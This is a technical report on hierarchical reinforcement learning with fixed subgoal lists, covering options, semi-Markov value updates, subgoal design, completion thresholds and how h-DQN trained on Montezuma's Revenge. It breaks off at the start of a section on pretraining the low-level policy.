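# Hierarchical reinforcement learning with a fixed set of subgoals: how the high-level policy chooses and what its subgoal traces show

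## Background: an agent that picks from a fixed list of subgoals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent's decisions between levels that work at different timescales. The simplest version has two levels. The upper level picks a subgoal, such as holding a key, from a short list that people wrote before training began. The lower level finds the individual moves that achieve it, and then the upper level picks again. Designers use this arrangement mostly for long tasks, where a reward may come only after hundreds of moves, and partly because people can read a record of the subgoals the agent chose.

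### States, actions, reward and value

The agent and its environment interact in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation. In a small game with a locked door, the state would include the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The agent then takes a primitive action, which lasts one time step, such as moving one square left. The environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that is very often zero. The new state may be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A decision problem with this property is a Markov decision process. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state.

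A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each available action. A flat agent has a single policy, which chooses primitive actions directly.

To compare policies one needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual choice is the discounted return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the action after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows the policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 keeps about 0.90 of its worth across 10 steps of delay, 0.55 across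 60 and only 0.05 across 300.

This set-up doesn't require a hierarchy. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that primitive actions alone can always express the best possible policy. But learning that policy in a large environment is often intractable, and a hierarchical agent typically gives up some performance to learn from less experience.

### One cycle of the two-level agent

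An agent might have four subgoals called Key, Door, Treasure and Exit. A subgoal is a condition on the state that the agent can be told to bring about. Key, for example, is the condition that the agent holds the key. The four subgoals form the subgoal set, the finite list from which the agent's high-level policy must choose.

At the start of an episode, the high-level policy receives the state and picks one subgoal from the set, such as Key. The low-level policy then takes the state and the chosen subgoal as input and outputs a primitive action. After each action, the program checks whether the agent holds the key. The low-level policy keeps acting until the agent has the key, the episode ends, or the agent reaches the time limit, which is the maximum number of steps it can spend on one subgoal. Unless the episode is over, the high-level policy then receives the current state and picks again.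 Many papers call the high-level policy a manager or meta-controller and the low-level policy a worker or controller.

The low-level policy takes the subgoal as part of its input, so it can choose different actions in the same state. In a corridor with the key at the left end and the exit at the right, the agent goes left when its subgoal is Key and right when it is Exit. An observer would need to know both the agent's position and its current subgoal to predict its next move.

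The two levels commonly learn from different rewards. In feudal or goal-conditioned methods, as *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes them, the high-level policy receives the task's reward, while the low-level policy receives a pseudo-reward that measures progress towards the current subgoal. The low-level policy is therefore rewarded for fetching the key when that is its subgoal, even if the key doesn't help with the task.

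Researchers call this cycle call-and-return, after the way a computer program calls a subroutine and waits for it to finish. Waiting is a design choice, and in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) distinguish two ways of running the same pair of trained policies: the agent can run each subtask until it ends, or the high-level policy can choose again at every time step. This report uses call-and-return by default.

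### Options and semi-Markov decision processes

The standard formal description of "a thing the agent can choose that lasts more than one step" is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has three components:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may choose it;
- a policy, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

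Their example is an option for opening a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, its termination condition is that the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states with a door. The subgoal Key can also be written as an option. Its initiation set could be every state in which the agent does not yet hold the key, its policy is the low-level policy with Key as input, and its termination probability is 1 where the agent holds the key and 0 elsewhere.

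The time limit is harder to express, because a termination condition that depends only on the current state cannot count steps. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose decisions depend on everything that has happened since the option began, including how long it has been running. Alternatively, an option can stop with probability 1/H at every step, which requires no step count and, as Klissarov and colleagues note, gives the same expected duration as a limit of H steps. However, such an option may stop after one step or run well past H. Some stopping rule of this kind is hard to avoid because, as the survey *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns, an option that cannot reach its subgoal may otherwise run for ever.

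Designers differ more on the initiation set. The same survey describes some who include only the states from which the option reliably reaches its end within a set number of steps, and others who include every state and let the high-level policy learn which choices make sense. An agent without a key cannot choose Door under the first approach, but under the second it can choose Door and waste time.

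The upper level's problem is a semi-Markov decision process, in which a choice can last a variable number of steps. One choice may take 10 steps and the next 25. Specifying such a process requires the joint probability of the next state and the time taken to reach it, not just the probability of each next state. Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process, together with any set of options that the agent always runs to termination, forms a semi-Markov decision process. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that existing methods for planning and learning in semi-Markov problems apply to options without change.

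The value of choosing option o in state s becomes

Q(s, o) = E[ R + γᵏ V(s′) ]

where k is the number of steps the option lasts, R is the discounted reward collected along the way, s′ is the state in which the option stops, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there, and E denotes the average over chance. The exponent k is the part to notice. The discount still counts time steps and not decisions, so a subgoal that takes 20 steps shrinks everything behind it by γ²⁰, exactly as 20 primitive actions would.

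### Fixed lists and generated subgoals

Much recent work does not use a fixed list of subgoals. In *S3* (2026), a method for continuous control, the high-level policy outputs a new vector g in the state space every c steps, and the low-level policy has to reach s + g, where s is the current state. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes a variant in which a function φ first condenses each state into a vector of d numbers. The high-level policy outputs a target vector g, and the low-level policy receives the reward −‖φ(s′) − g‖², the negative squared distance between the condensed form of the state it reached and the target. In FeUdal Networks, a deep-learning system from 2017 that Luo covers in the course slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the high-level policy outputs a direction, which the low-level policy follows for a fixed number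 of steps.

With a fixed list, the high-level policy compares a handful of values and picks the subgoal with the highest. A policy that generates subgoals must instead output a point in a space that contains infinitely many, most of which have no name and some of which the agent may be unable to reach. Success on a listed subgoal such as Key is binary, because the agent either has the key or doesn't, whereas it can only be more or less close to a target vector. The programmer also knows what Key means before training, and that meaning stays the same afterwards. A vector in a learned space has to be interpreted, and if training keeps changing φ, the same vector can represent different situations at different points in training.

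A serious advantage of generated subgoals is that no one has to foresee them. A four-item list cannot express "wait behind the pillar until the guard has gone". The 2022 survey concludes that a small discrete set of behaviours can greatly speed up learning in low-dimensional environments, but that truly complex environments will need a large continuous range. That is probably right for a robot arm, where any position can be a useful target. It is less obvious for tasks that divide into a few recognisable stages, and researchers still use fixed lists for those. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) starts from the feudal scheme because each of its environments has a fixed set of goals, and it uses reinforcement learning only to learn which goal to select.

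"Fixed" applies to the list alone. The agent still has to learn when to choose each subgoal, and usually how to reach it.

### A short history

The idea of two levels that communicate through commands goes back to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992). Dayan and Hinton divided a maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on down to single squares, with a manager for every region. Managers between the top and bottom levels had a fixed list of five commands: go north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the present region. Most later systems keep their principle of "reward hiding", in which a sub-manager earns its reward for carrying out the command, even when the command was a mistake, and earns nothing for a lucky result it was not told to produce. They also needed a time-out for commands that were impossible to carry out. On a 32 by 32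 maze, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than a flat learner and then overtook it, though Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune either and advised care in reading the curves.

Sutton and colleagues introduced options in 1999 and illustrated them with a grid of four rooms. They wrote two options by hand for each room, one for each doorway. A planner using these eight options worked out its route room by room instead of square by square.

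A year later, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) presented MAXQ, a method that breaks a task into a hierarchy of subtasks and the value function into matching parts. The programmer names the subgoals and states which subtask may call which, and the agent learns how to behave within that hierarchy. In the paper's main example, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to fetch a passenger and deliver them to a destination. The programmer defines the subtasks Get, Put and Navigate, each of which ends when the taxi achieves its subgoal. Dietterich hoped that later research would automate most of the programmer's work.

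Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) introduced neural networks at both levels in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, h-DQN, played the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* by choosing among on-screen objects, such as a key, doors and ladders, that a purpose-built detector had picked out. Much of the field has since pursued Dietterich's hope, and the overview by Klissarov and colleagues mostly catalogues ways for agents to discover options from their own experience, from recorded data or with the help of large language models. Some work still uses finite lists given in advance. Qian and colleagues, for example, start from a finite option set and ask how to turn a person's written instructions into separate rewards for the two levels.

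### The key-and-treasure task

A small invented task lets us check claims about such agents by hand. An agent in a building gets a small reward for reaching a nearby exit and a larger one for reaching a treasure behind a locked door. It picks from four subgoals.

| Subgoal | Steps needed | Must come after | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 10 | nothing | 1 | episode ends |
| Key | 20 | nothing | 0 | agent holds the key |
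| Door | 15 | Key | 0 | door is open |
| Treasure | 25 | Door | 5 | episode ends |

Step counts start when the high-level policy chooses a subgoal, so Exit is always 10 steps away, whether or not the agent has the key. The policy may choose any subgoal the agent has not yet reached, including one whose prerequisite is missing. In that case, the subgoal runs to its time limit, changes nothing and returns control to the high-level policy. The limit must be at least 25 steps, or the agent could never reach the treasure.

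Exit always succeeds. If any other subgoal is chosen when its prerequisite is in place, the low-level policy reaches it with probability p, the subgoal reliability. A failure ends the episode with no reward. Until stated otherwise, p is 1.

In this task, a reward n steps away is worth its size times γⁿ. The return defined above would multiply it by γⁿ⁻¹ instead. The extra factor of γ is the same for every plan, so it doesn't change how the plans rank.

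At γ = 0.99, the value of each subgoal in the long plan can be calculated by working backwards from the end. Once the door is open, Treasure is worth 5 × 0.99²⁵, or 3.89. When the agent has the key but has not opened the door, Door is worth 5 × 0.99¹⁵⁺²⁵, or 3.34. At the start, Key is worth 5 × 0.99²⁰⁺¹⁵⁺²⁵, or 2.74.

A subgoal trace is the ordered record of the subgoals chosen in an episode, with how long each lasted and how it ended. For an agent that follows the long plan it reads:

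| Decision | Subgoal | Starts at step | Lasts | How it ended | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key | 0 | 20 steps | reached | 0 |
| 2 | Door | 20 | 15 steps | reached | 0 |
| 3 | Treasure | 35 | 25 steps | reached, episode over | 5 |

The episode lasts 60 time steps, so a flat agent would have made 60 decisions. The high-level policy made three, and this number is the effective episode length. The trace alone does not show whether these subgoals governed the 60 primitive actions. A trace is faithful to the degree that its subgoals governed the agent's actions and correctly describe what the agent was doing.

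If the agent tried Door first and hit the 30-step time limit, its trace would have four rows. The new top row would be "Door, 30 steps, time limit", the treasure would come at step 90, and the plan would be worth 2.02 instead of 2.74. The shortest successful trace has one row, "Exit, 10 steps, reached", and a value of 0.90. Exit is a shortcut subgoal, which leads directly to some reward or to the end of the episode and bypasses a plan of several subgoals.

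## Writing the list of subgoals

The high-level policy can choose only from its list of subgoals, so much of the human judgement in this kind of agent goes into writing that list. The designer decides which subgoals to include, how the program tests whether each one has been reached, in which states the high-level policy may choose it, how long an attempt may last, and whether primitive actions are also available.

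### Which conditions to include

A list has good coverage if the agent can compose the best behaviour, or nearly the best, from its subgoals. Suppose the designer of the key-and-treasure task forgets to list Door. Choosing Treasure while the door is closed changes nothing, so no sequence of the remaining subgoals reaches the treasure. However long it trains, the agent can do no better than leave by the exit, for 0.90 instead of 2.74. To an observer, it will look as if the agent prefers a small, quick reward.

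The designer could also repair the list by widening Treasure to include opening the door. Treasure then takes 40 steps once the agent has the key, so the time limit must be at least 40. The low-level policy also has to learn a longer sequence of behaviour that succeeds only at the end. The plan's value is 2.74 again, but the trace no longer records when the door opened.

Granularity is the amount of behaviour that each subgoal covers. The designer might split Key into three waypoints of 7, 7 and 6 steps that must be reached in order, with the key itself as the last. The table compares the lists when every subgoal on the way to the treasure succeeds (p = 1) and when each succeeds 80% of the time.

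| List | Decisions to reach the treasure | Value of that plan, p = 1 | Value of that plan, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2.74 | 1.40 |
| Door left out | impossible | none | none |
| Door left out, Treasure widened | 2 | 2.74 | 1.75 |
| Key split into three | 5 | 2.74 | 0.896 |

Splitting doesn't lower the plan's value if every subgoal succeeds. At p = 0.8, however, the five-subgoal plan is worth slightly less than Exit, at 0.904, so the split alone makes Exit the better choice. That rate is pessimistic for the waypoints, because a 7-step walk should succeed more often than a 20-step one. The split plan is worth as much as the original if each of the three pieces succeeds about 93% of the time. Splitting also makes the treasure harder to find by chance. A high-level policy that picks at random among the unreached subgoals finds it in one episode out of 8 with the original list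 and one in 32 with the split list. This is because at every stage one choice makes progress, Exit ends the episode, and the rest only waste time.

In experiments, the best number of subgoals has varied by task. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, compared lists for DoorKey, a grid task in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. A list of those three subgoals led to higher returns and faster learning than a five-item list that added "navigate to key" and "navigate to door". It also did better than the single instruction "go to goal". *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) varied the number of subgoals that a policy generates for itself. In large mazes, the agent did poorly with no subgoals and well with a moderate number. But in robot manipulation it did best with one, perhaps because extra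 subgoals interfere with precise control.

Two subgoals overlap when one state satisfies both. If the list contained both Door and "next to the door", an agent that had just opened the door would satisfy both, and it would have taken almost the same path whichever it chose. The two choices would have similar values, so small learning errors would determine which one the policy chose, and two agents that behave alike could leave different traces. The original list has a milder overlap, since an agent with the key in hand and the door open satisfies both Key and Door. This overlap is harmless because the policy may choose only unreached subgoals.

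Subgoals can also be alternatives to one another without overlapping. *Mixed-Initiative Bayesian Sub-Goal Optimization in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Vo and Leong, 2024) used a maze with two keys and two doors, where an agent needs only one key and its matching door to reach the target. Agents that treated all four subgoals as equally useful tended to collect both keys and open both doors.

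### Testing whether the agent has reached a subgoal

*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) applies two checks to every candidate subtask for a household robot. A program must be able to test for the subtask's completion with a yes-or-no condition on the state of the environment, and meeting that condition must be real progress towards the task. When the task is to pack a lunch box, "approach box" fails the first check because it is hard to define how close is close enough. "Open gripper" fails the second because the robot may also open its gripper during a failed attempt. In *StructRL*, the robot is rewarded for completing subtasks, and no high-level policy chooses among them, but the same checks make sense for a subgoal set.

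The Key subgoal passes both checks, but its wording can still cause trouble. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison wrote a program that labels each moment of a DoorKey episode with the current subgoal. The first label is picking up the key, and it applies until the agent carries the key. If the agent opened the door and then dropped the key, the label went back to picking up the key, although the agent no longer needed it. "Holds the key" is a different condition from "has picked up the key", which requires a memory of earlier steps. A designer can instead test whether an event has just happened. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* defines "collect apples" by a single transition, in which the agent stands next to an apple, takes the collect action and ends up with the apple collected.

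Subgoals about position need a threshold, the distance within which the agent counts as having arrived. If the subgoal Exit counted as reached when the agent was still two squares from the exit, the trace would record a success, but the episode would continue without a reward.

*Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the threshold for reaching a subgoal matters. The experiments used two hierarchical algorithms, HAC and HiTS, and multiplied their originally tuned thresholds by factors from 0.25 to 4. In one task, Drawbridge, the agent must steer a ship with no brakes through a bridge at the moment it opens. HAC's success rate there was 97.5% at a quarter of the tuned threshold, 60.1% at half, 10.8% at the tuned value and below 1% at twice or four times that value. A loose threshold lets the low-level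 policy learn to arrive imprecisely, but a strict one can leave it with no successes to learn from early in training.

Their remedy is to tighten the threshold as the low-level policy improves. The program stores how far the agent ended up from its subgoal in each of the last 1,000 attempts and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of those distances, such as the distance within which the closest tenth of attempts ended. With that quantile, HAC's success rate on Drawbridge was between 88.7% and 98.5% whatever the starting threshold. With the median, the success rate never reached 20%, so the designer still has to tune the quantile. More recent work has not found a universal setting either. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a threshold to decide when a target is reachable enough to attempt. The best value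 was intermediate in one maze and stricter in another where the agent's body was harder to control.

All of these systems generate their subgoals, so the results apply to a fixed list only where its subgoals are positions. Even then, an adaptive threshold makes traces harder to interpret, because the criterion for "reached" is looser early in training than later.

### Where a subgoal may start and how long it may run

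Barring Door until the agent has the key rules out the wasted attempt that cut the plan's value from 2.74 to 2.02. But the designer has to be right about the prerequisite. If the door is sometimes unlocked, the agent will still fetch the key every time.

Yin and colleagues sort subtasks into ordered groups and withhold rewards for steps done out of order. The robot must open the lunch box first, may then add the chicken and the apple in either order, and must close the box last. A designer could use the same groups as initiation sets. An agent can also discover prerequisites for itself. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025), every resource in a crafting game starts as a candidate subgoal. The agent learns to obtain some resources, then plays repeatedly to find out which other resources they make reachable.

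Initiation sets also depend on how the program describes the state. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025) divided a continuous world into grid cells. They noticed that a cell containing a locked door does not specify which side of the door the agent is on. A planner can then set a subgoal that the agent cannot reach. They solved this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell.

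The time limit ends attempts that still go wrong. *HERAKLES* (2025), a system whose high-level policy is a language model, combines a time limit with a cap on the number of subgoals per episode, and it can also penalize each high-level decision. A short limit cuts off attempts that would have succeeded, especially early in training, when the low-level policy is slow, while a long one wastes many steps on every impossible subgoal. In the key-and-treasure task, an agent that tries Door first and then follows the long plan gets 2.02 with a limit of 30 steps but only 1.00 with a limit of 100, barely more than it would get from Exit. Each subgoal can have its own limit. If Door, which normally takes 15 steps, has a limit of 20, the agent gets 2.24 after the same mistake.

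### Whether to keep primitive actions

The list of subgoals can also include primitive actions. With these available, the agent can always express the best policy, which a predefined set of options may exclude. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors that fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent that could still choose individual movements might open it.

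If the list lacked Door but included primitive actions, the key-and-treasure agent could choose Key, take 15 primitive actions to open the door and then choose Treasure. The plan is again worth 2.74, but it takes 17 high-level decisions instead of three. The agent also has to find the 15 primitive actions without a subgoal reward along the way, and 15 of the trace's 17 rows are single movements that are hard to interpret.

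If people need to read an agent's traces, it is usually better to leave primitive actions off the list, provided that someone has checked that the subgoals cover the task. One way to check is to give a trial agent access to primitive actions as well. If it keeps using them at the same point in the task, the list may be missing a subgoal there.

### Where lists have come from

Lists of subgoals have traditionally come from human experts. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020) wrote lists of subtasks for two training scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. In one scenario, Build Marines, the agent practised building supply depots, then barracks, then marines with the barracks already in place, and finally practised the whole scenario. It moved to the next subtask when its average reward passed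 a hand-set threshold or it had used up its share of 10 million training samples. The order was fixed, so no high-level policy chose among the subtasks.

The best of five agents averaged 6.7 on Build Marines and the worst averaged 0.1, compared with 3 for an earlier flat agent that had used 600 million samples. On Collect Minerals and Gas, the method scored 478.5 and the flat agent 3,978. Xu and colleagues suggest that Build Marines mainly rewards doing distinct things in the right order, while Collect Minerals and Gas rewards doing simple things very efficiently. An expert's list supplies the order but does little for efficiency. Both results were far below those of a human expert, who scored 133 on Build Marines and 7,566 on Collect Minerals and Gas, and of another flat agent, which reached 123 and 5,055 with 10 billion samples. The list helped locate failures, since separate learning curves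 for each subtask showed that the worst Build Marines agent had barely learned to build barracks.

Jewett and Saisubramanian ask the expert for a simplified map of the task instead of a sequence. A planner finds the shortest route on the map and makes the next place on that route the subgoal, and a single low-level policy learns to get there. They compared a detailed map made of grid cells with a coarse one made of rooms and nearby objects, using five training runs per task. Agents solved DoorKey with either map. In single-room mazes, the coarse map gave almost no guidance and agents did poorly. With the grid map, agents succeeded in over 90% of mazes with more walls than the ones they trained on.

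This seems to contradict the DoorKey result in which three subgoals beat five. The results may differ because a planner with a map can chain dozens of small subgoals without error, while a learned high-level policy has to discover the sequence by trial and error. The low-level policy in this system also received extra reward for progress on the map, so a finer map gave it more frequent feedback.

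Language models can now draft the list of subgoals. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison had one propose several lists for DoorKey, trained an agent with each, and kept the three-item list because it gave the highest average return. In Yin and colleagues' system, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the subtasks and their order before training. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, a robot-control model trained with rewards based on these subtasks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 41.5% for the best competing reinforcement learning method.

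*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) gave a language model 50 sample trajectories from TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. The model wrote one program that divides a trajectory into subgoals and another that tests whether the agent has achieved a subgoal. For a birch trapdoor, the subgoals were one birch log, six planks and one trapdoor. An agent trained on such subgoals succeeded in 56% of games, compared with 58% for subgoals made by hand. The agent's high-level policy writes each subgoal as text, which makes it more flexible than a policy that chooses from a short fixed list.

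Lu and colleagues then replaced a random quarter of the item names in the subgoals with wrong ones. Success fell to 9%, well below the 28% of an agent with no subgoals. Slightly clumsy subgoals did little harm, but the drop caused by wrong ones is a good reason to test a list, whoever drafted it.

A list of subgoals can also be learned from recorded behaviour. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, a neural network sorts stretches of demonstrations into a fixed number of categories without information about the demonstrators' goals, and the high-level policy chooses among those categories. Someone then has to work out what each category means, so this approach loses one of the main advantages of a written list.

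### Bias in the list

Ma and colleagues argue that human-written subgoals inevitably introduce bias, because the ones people think of are not necessarily the best. They tested the effect of misleading subgoals on h-DQN, the 2016 agent that played *Montezuma's Revenge*, in the maze with two keys. With a sensible list, h-DQN's average return during training was 0.458 out of a possible 1. Adding misleading subgoals in the corners of the rooms reduced this to 0.143. A flat agent trained with the algorithm PPO did better than h-DQN with either list, averaging 0.757.

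Ma and colleagues let the agent prune the list. Experts supply candidates and mark which pairs probably belong together or exclude each other. During training, the agent learns the probability that each combination of candidates is the right one to keep, and the high-level policy increasingly picks subgoals from the most probable combination. This method averaged 0.876 with the sensible list and 0.727 with the misleading additions, a much smaller drop. The method assumes that the candidates already include a subset that breaks the task down well. Because pruning only removes subgoals, it would not help a designer who forgot Door.

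Jewett and Saisubramanian instead make the subgoals advisory. Their low-level policy receives the subgoal as an extra input but learns from the reward for the task itself, plus a bonus for progress on the map. The bonus is designed not to change which policy is best. They prove that the best policy remains available, because the subgoal depends only on the state and the task, so adding it as an input doesn't rule out any policy. With enough training, and a learning algorithm that converges to the best policy, the agent could overcome even a very inaccurate map. However, it may learn to ignore its subgoals, and then its trace no longer describes what it is doing.

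A designer might deliberately leave "break the window" off the list to express a preference that the reward leaves out. Jewett and Saisubramanian also see the expert's map as a way to express such preferences. This omission only prevents the high-level policy from choosing "break the window" as a subgoal. A low-level policy could still break the window on its way to the treasure if nothing in its own reward discouraged it.

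### A checklist for the designer

- Write out the best known plan using only subgoals on the list, then do the same for an awkward case such as a jammed door. Add a subgoal, or allow primitive actions, wherever there is a gap.
- Run every completion test on recorded episodes, including failed ones. Look for subgoals that failed episodes satisfy just as often, and for pairs that become true at the same moment.
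- Check what each test returns after the agent drops an object or undoes a step.
- For subgoals about position, try several thresholds and fix the final one before comparing traces.
- Multiply the expected reliabilities along the longest plan and compare its value with that of the quickest exit.
- Bar a subgoal from a state only if it is certain to be useless there.
- Set each time limit above the longest successful attempt, and work out what one wasted attempt costs.
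- Train one agent with the list and a flat agent without it. If the flat agent does better, suspect the list first.

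## Training the two levels

Once the list of subgoals is written, the agent has to learn how to reach each one and which one to choose. The two levels learn from different rewards but from the same stream of experience, and most of the difficulty in training them comes from sharing that experience.

### One reward and one update for each level

In the simplest scheme, the low-level policy receives a reward of 1 when the completion test for its current subgoal succeeds and 0 at every other step. At γ = 0.99, a 20-step route to the key is worth 0.82 and a 30-step route 0.74, so the discount alone favours the shorter route. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty of 1 for an attempt that ends in failure and a much smaller penalty for each step before the attempt ends.

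The high-level policy, which earns the task's own reward, can learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the value of each choice o in each state s and corrects it from experience. Suppose the agent chose subgoal o in state s, and k steps later the attempt ended in state s′. The correction is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where R = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏrₖ is the discounted reward from those k steps, and the maximum runs over the subgoals o′ available in s′. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target, R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′). If the episode is over, the target is R alone. With k = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, which the low-level policy can use with its own reward.

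If an agent chooses Key at the start of the key-and-treasure task and gets the key 20 steps later without receiving any reward, R is 0. Its best next choice is Door, with a value of 3.345, so the target is 0.99²⁰ × 3.345 = 2.736. If the old estimate for Key was 1.0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 1.0 + 0.1 × (2.736 − 1.0) = 1.174.

Many papers write R as r₁ + γr₂ + …, with every exponent one lower, which doesn't change how plans rank. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses this form for Wayfarer, an agent that discovers its own options. The paper also simplifies the update by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, whether or not the option has ended, so an option that ends sooner gets credit for some of what the agent did afterwards.

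### How h-DQN learned

h-DQN, the agent that Kulkarni and colleagues built in 2016, shows how the two updates fit together when both levels are neural networks. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it ran the following cycle.

1. The high-level network receives the last four screen images and picks an object, such as the key, as the subgoal.
2. The low-level network receives the same images plus a mask that marks the object's location, and picks a move.
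3. An "internal critic", a program that checks relations such as "the agent has reached the key", rewards the low-level network if the relation holds.
4. The program stores this step in a replay memory, a store of past experience from which training draws random samples. The low level's memory holds a million steps.
5. When the agent reaches the object or the episode ends, the program writes one record to a separate memory of 50,000 entries for the high level. The record contains the starting screen, the subgoal, the points scored and the final screen.

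The high-level record leaves out how long the attempt took, so the update cannot use γᵏ. In h-DQN, Kulkarni and colleagues instead add up the points without discounting and multiply the next value by γ once per decision. In the key-and-treasure task, that rule would value the long plan at 4.90, or 4.85 if the agent first wasted an attempt on Door, so an agent trained with it would have very little reason to avoid wasting time. The semi-Markov update gives values of 2.74 and 2.02.

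Both levels explore by sometimes choosing at random. The low level has a separate exploration rate for each subgoal, which falls as the low level gets better at reaching that subgoal. The high level chose entirely at random for about the first 2.3 million steps, so that the low level could practise. Both levels then trained together for another 2 million steps.

Kulkarni and colleagues first tried a version without neural networks on a chain of six states. The agent starts in state 2, and the episode ends in state 1, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited state 6 and 0.01 otherwise. Moving left always works, but moving right works only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. Flat Q-learning learned to walk straight to state 1 for a reward of 0.01. The hierarchical agent, which could choose any state as its subgoal, learned to choose states 4, 5 and 6 and earned an average reward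 of about 0.13 over ten runs. The best possible average is about 0.21, because an agent that always tries to go right reaches state 6 before state 1 only one time in five.

A flat policy has to treat state 4 the same way on the outward and the return trip, because none of the six states records whether the agent has already been to state 6. The hierarchical agent can use its subgoals to pursue state 6 on the way out and state 1 on the way back. This advantage has little to do with exploration.

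In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs down ladders, avoids a skull, takes a key for 100 points and carries it to a door for another 300. Earlier deep-learning agents almost never reached the first reward. DQN, the standard one, scored 0, and the best averaged 4.16. h-DQN reached about 400 points per episode. It learned to reach easy objects first, such as the middle ladder, and during joint training it chose the key and the bottom ladders more and more often. In one test run, it went straight for the key and was killed by the skull. It then chose the bottom-right ladder, the key and the door, and reached all three.

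This room was one of 24 in the game's first level. Kulkarni and colleagues listed what the agent would need to play the others, including short-term memory and a way to interrupt a subgoal.

Go-Explore, presented in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), mastered the game without a list of subgoals. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, picks a promising one, returns to it by restoring the simulator's saved state, and explores from there with random actions. It then trains a policy to imitate the best trajectories. These policies averaged 43,791 points without knowledge specific to the game, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. When Go-Explore could also use the agent's position, room, level and keys to group similar situations, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

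The first room is still a popular test. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it with the same two rewards and h-DQN's low-level network. With the options Wayfarer discovers, an agent can reach the key in a handful of high-level decisions instead of about 70 primitive actions. Across the whole game, Lintunen and Machado's agent beat the three strong agents they compared it with, but none of the four outscored the human reference player.

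### Why the high-level problem shifts

Q-learning assumes that a given choice in a given state leads to the same range of outcomes throughout training. This holds for primitive actions such as moving left, but not for subgoals. The outcome of choosing Key depends on how well the low-level policy fetches keys, which changes during training.

Suppose each subgoal on the way to the treasure succeeds half the time early in training. Choosing Key at the start is then worth 0.34, so the high-level policy should choose Exit, which is worth 0.90. Key is worth 1.40 when the success rate reaches 80% and 2.74 when it reaches 100%. The correct choice changes even though the state and the list of subgoals stay the same. If the high-level policy has stopped choosing Key by then, it will have no new experience from which to learn this, and the low-level policy won't get the practice it needs to improve.

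A replay memory makes the lag worse, a problem Klissarov and colleagues also discuss. If half the stored attempts at Key date from when it succeeded 50% of the time and half from when it always succeeded, the high-level policy would learn from a 75% success rate. Even with a correct value for Door, its estimate for Key would settle near 2.05 instead of 2.74. A learned initiation set has the same problem, because the states from which the agent can reach Door depend on its current skill.

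The low-level policy's problem shifts less. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues explain in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2026) that if each option's value depends only on its own reward, the high-level policy affects that option only through the states in which it starts. If the high-level policy begins to favour Door, the low level gets more practice at doors, but what counts as opening one doesn't change. This depends on how the designer sets up the problem. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the current subgoal is part of the low level's state, so the high-level policy helps determine the next low-level state whenever it picks a new subgoal.

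### Pretraining, freezing and relabelling

The most direct remedy is to train the low level first. As Klissarov and colleagues describe, the high-level policy often first chooses subgoals uniformly at random, as in h-DQN's first phase, and starts to learn only when the low level is competent.

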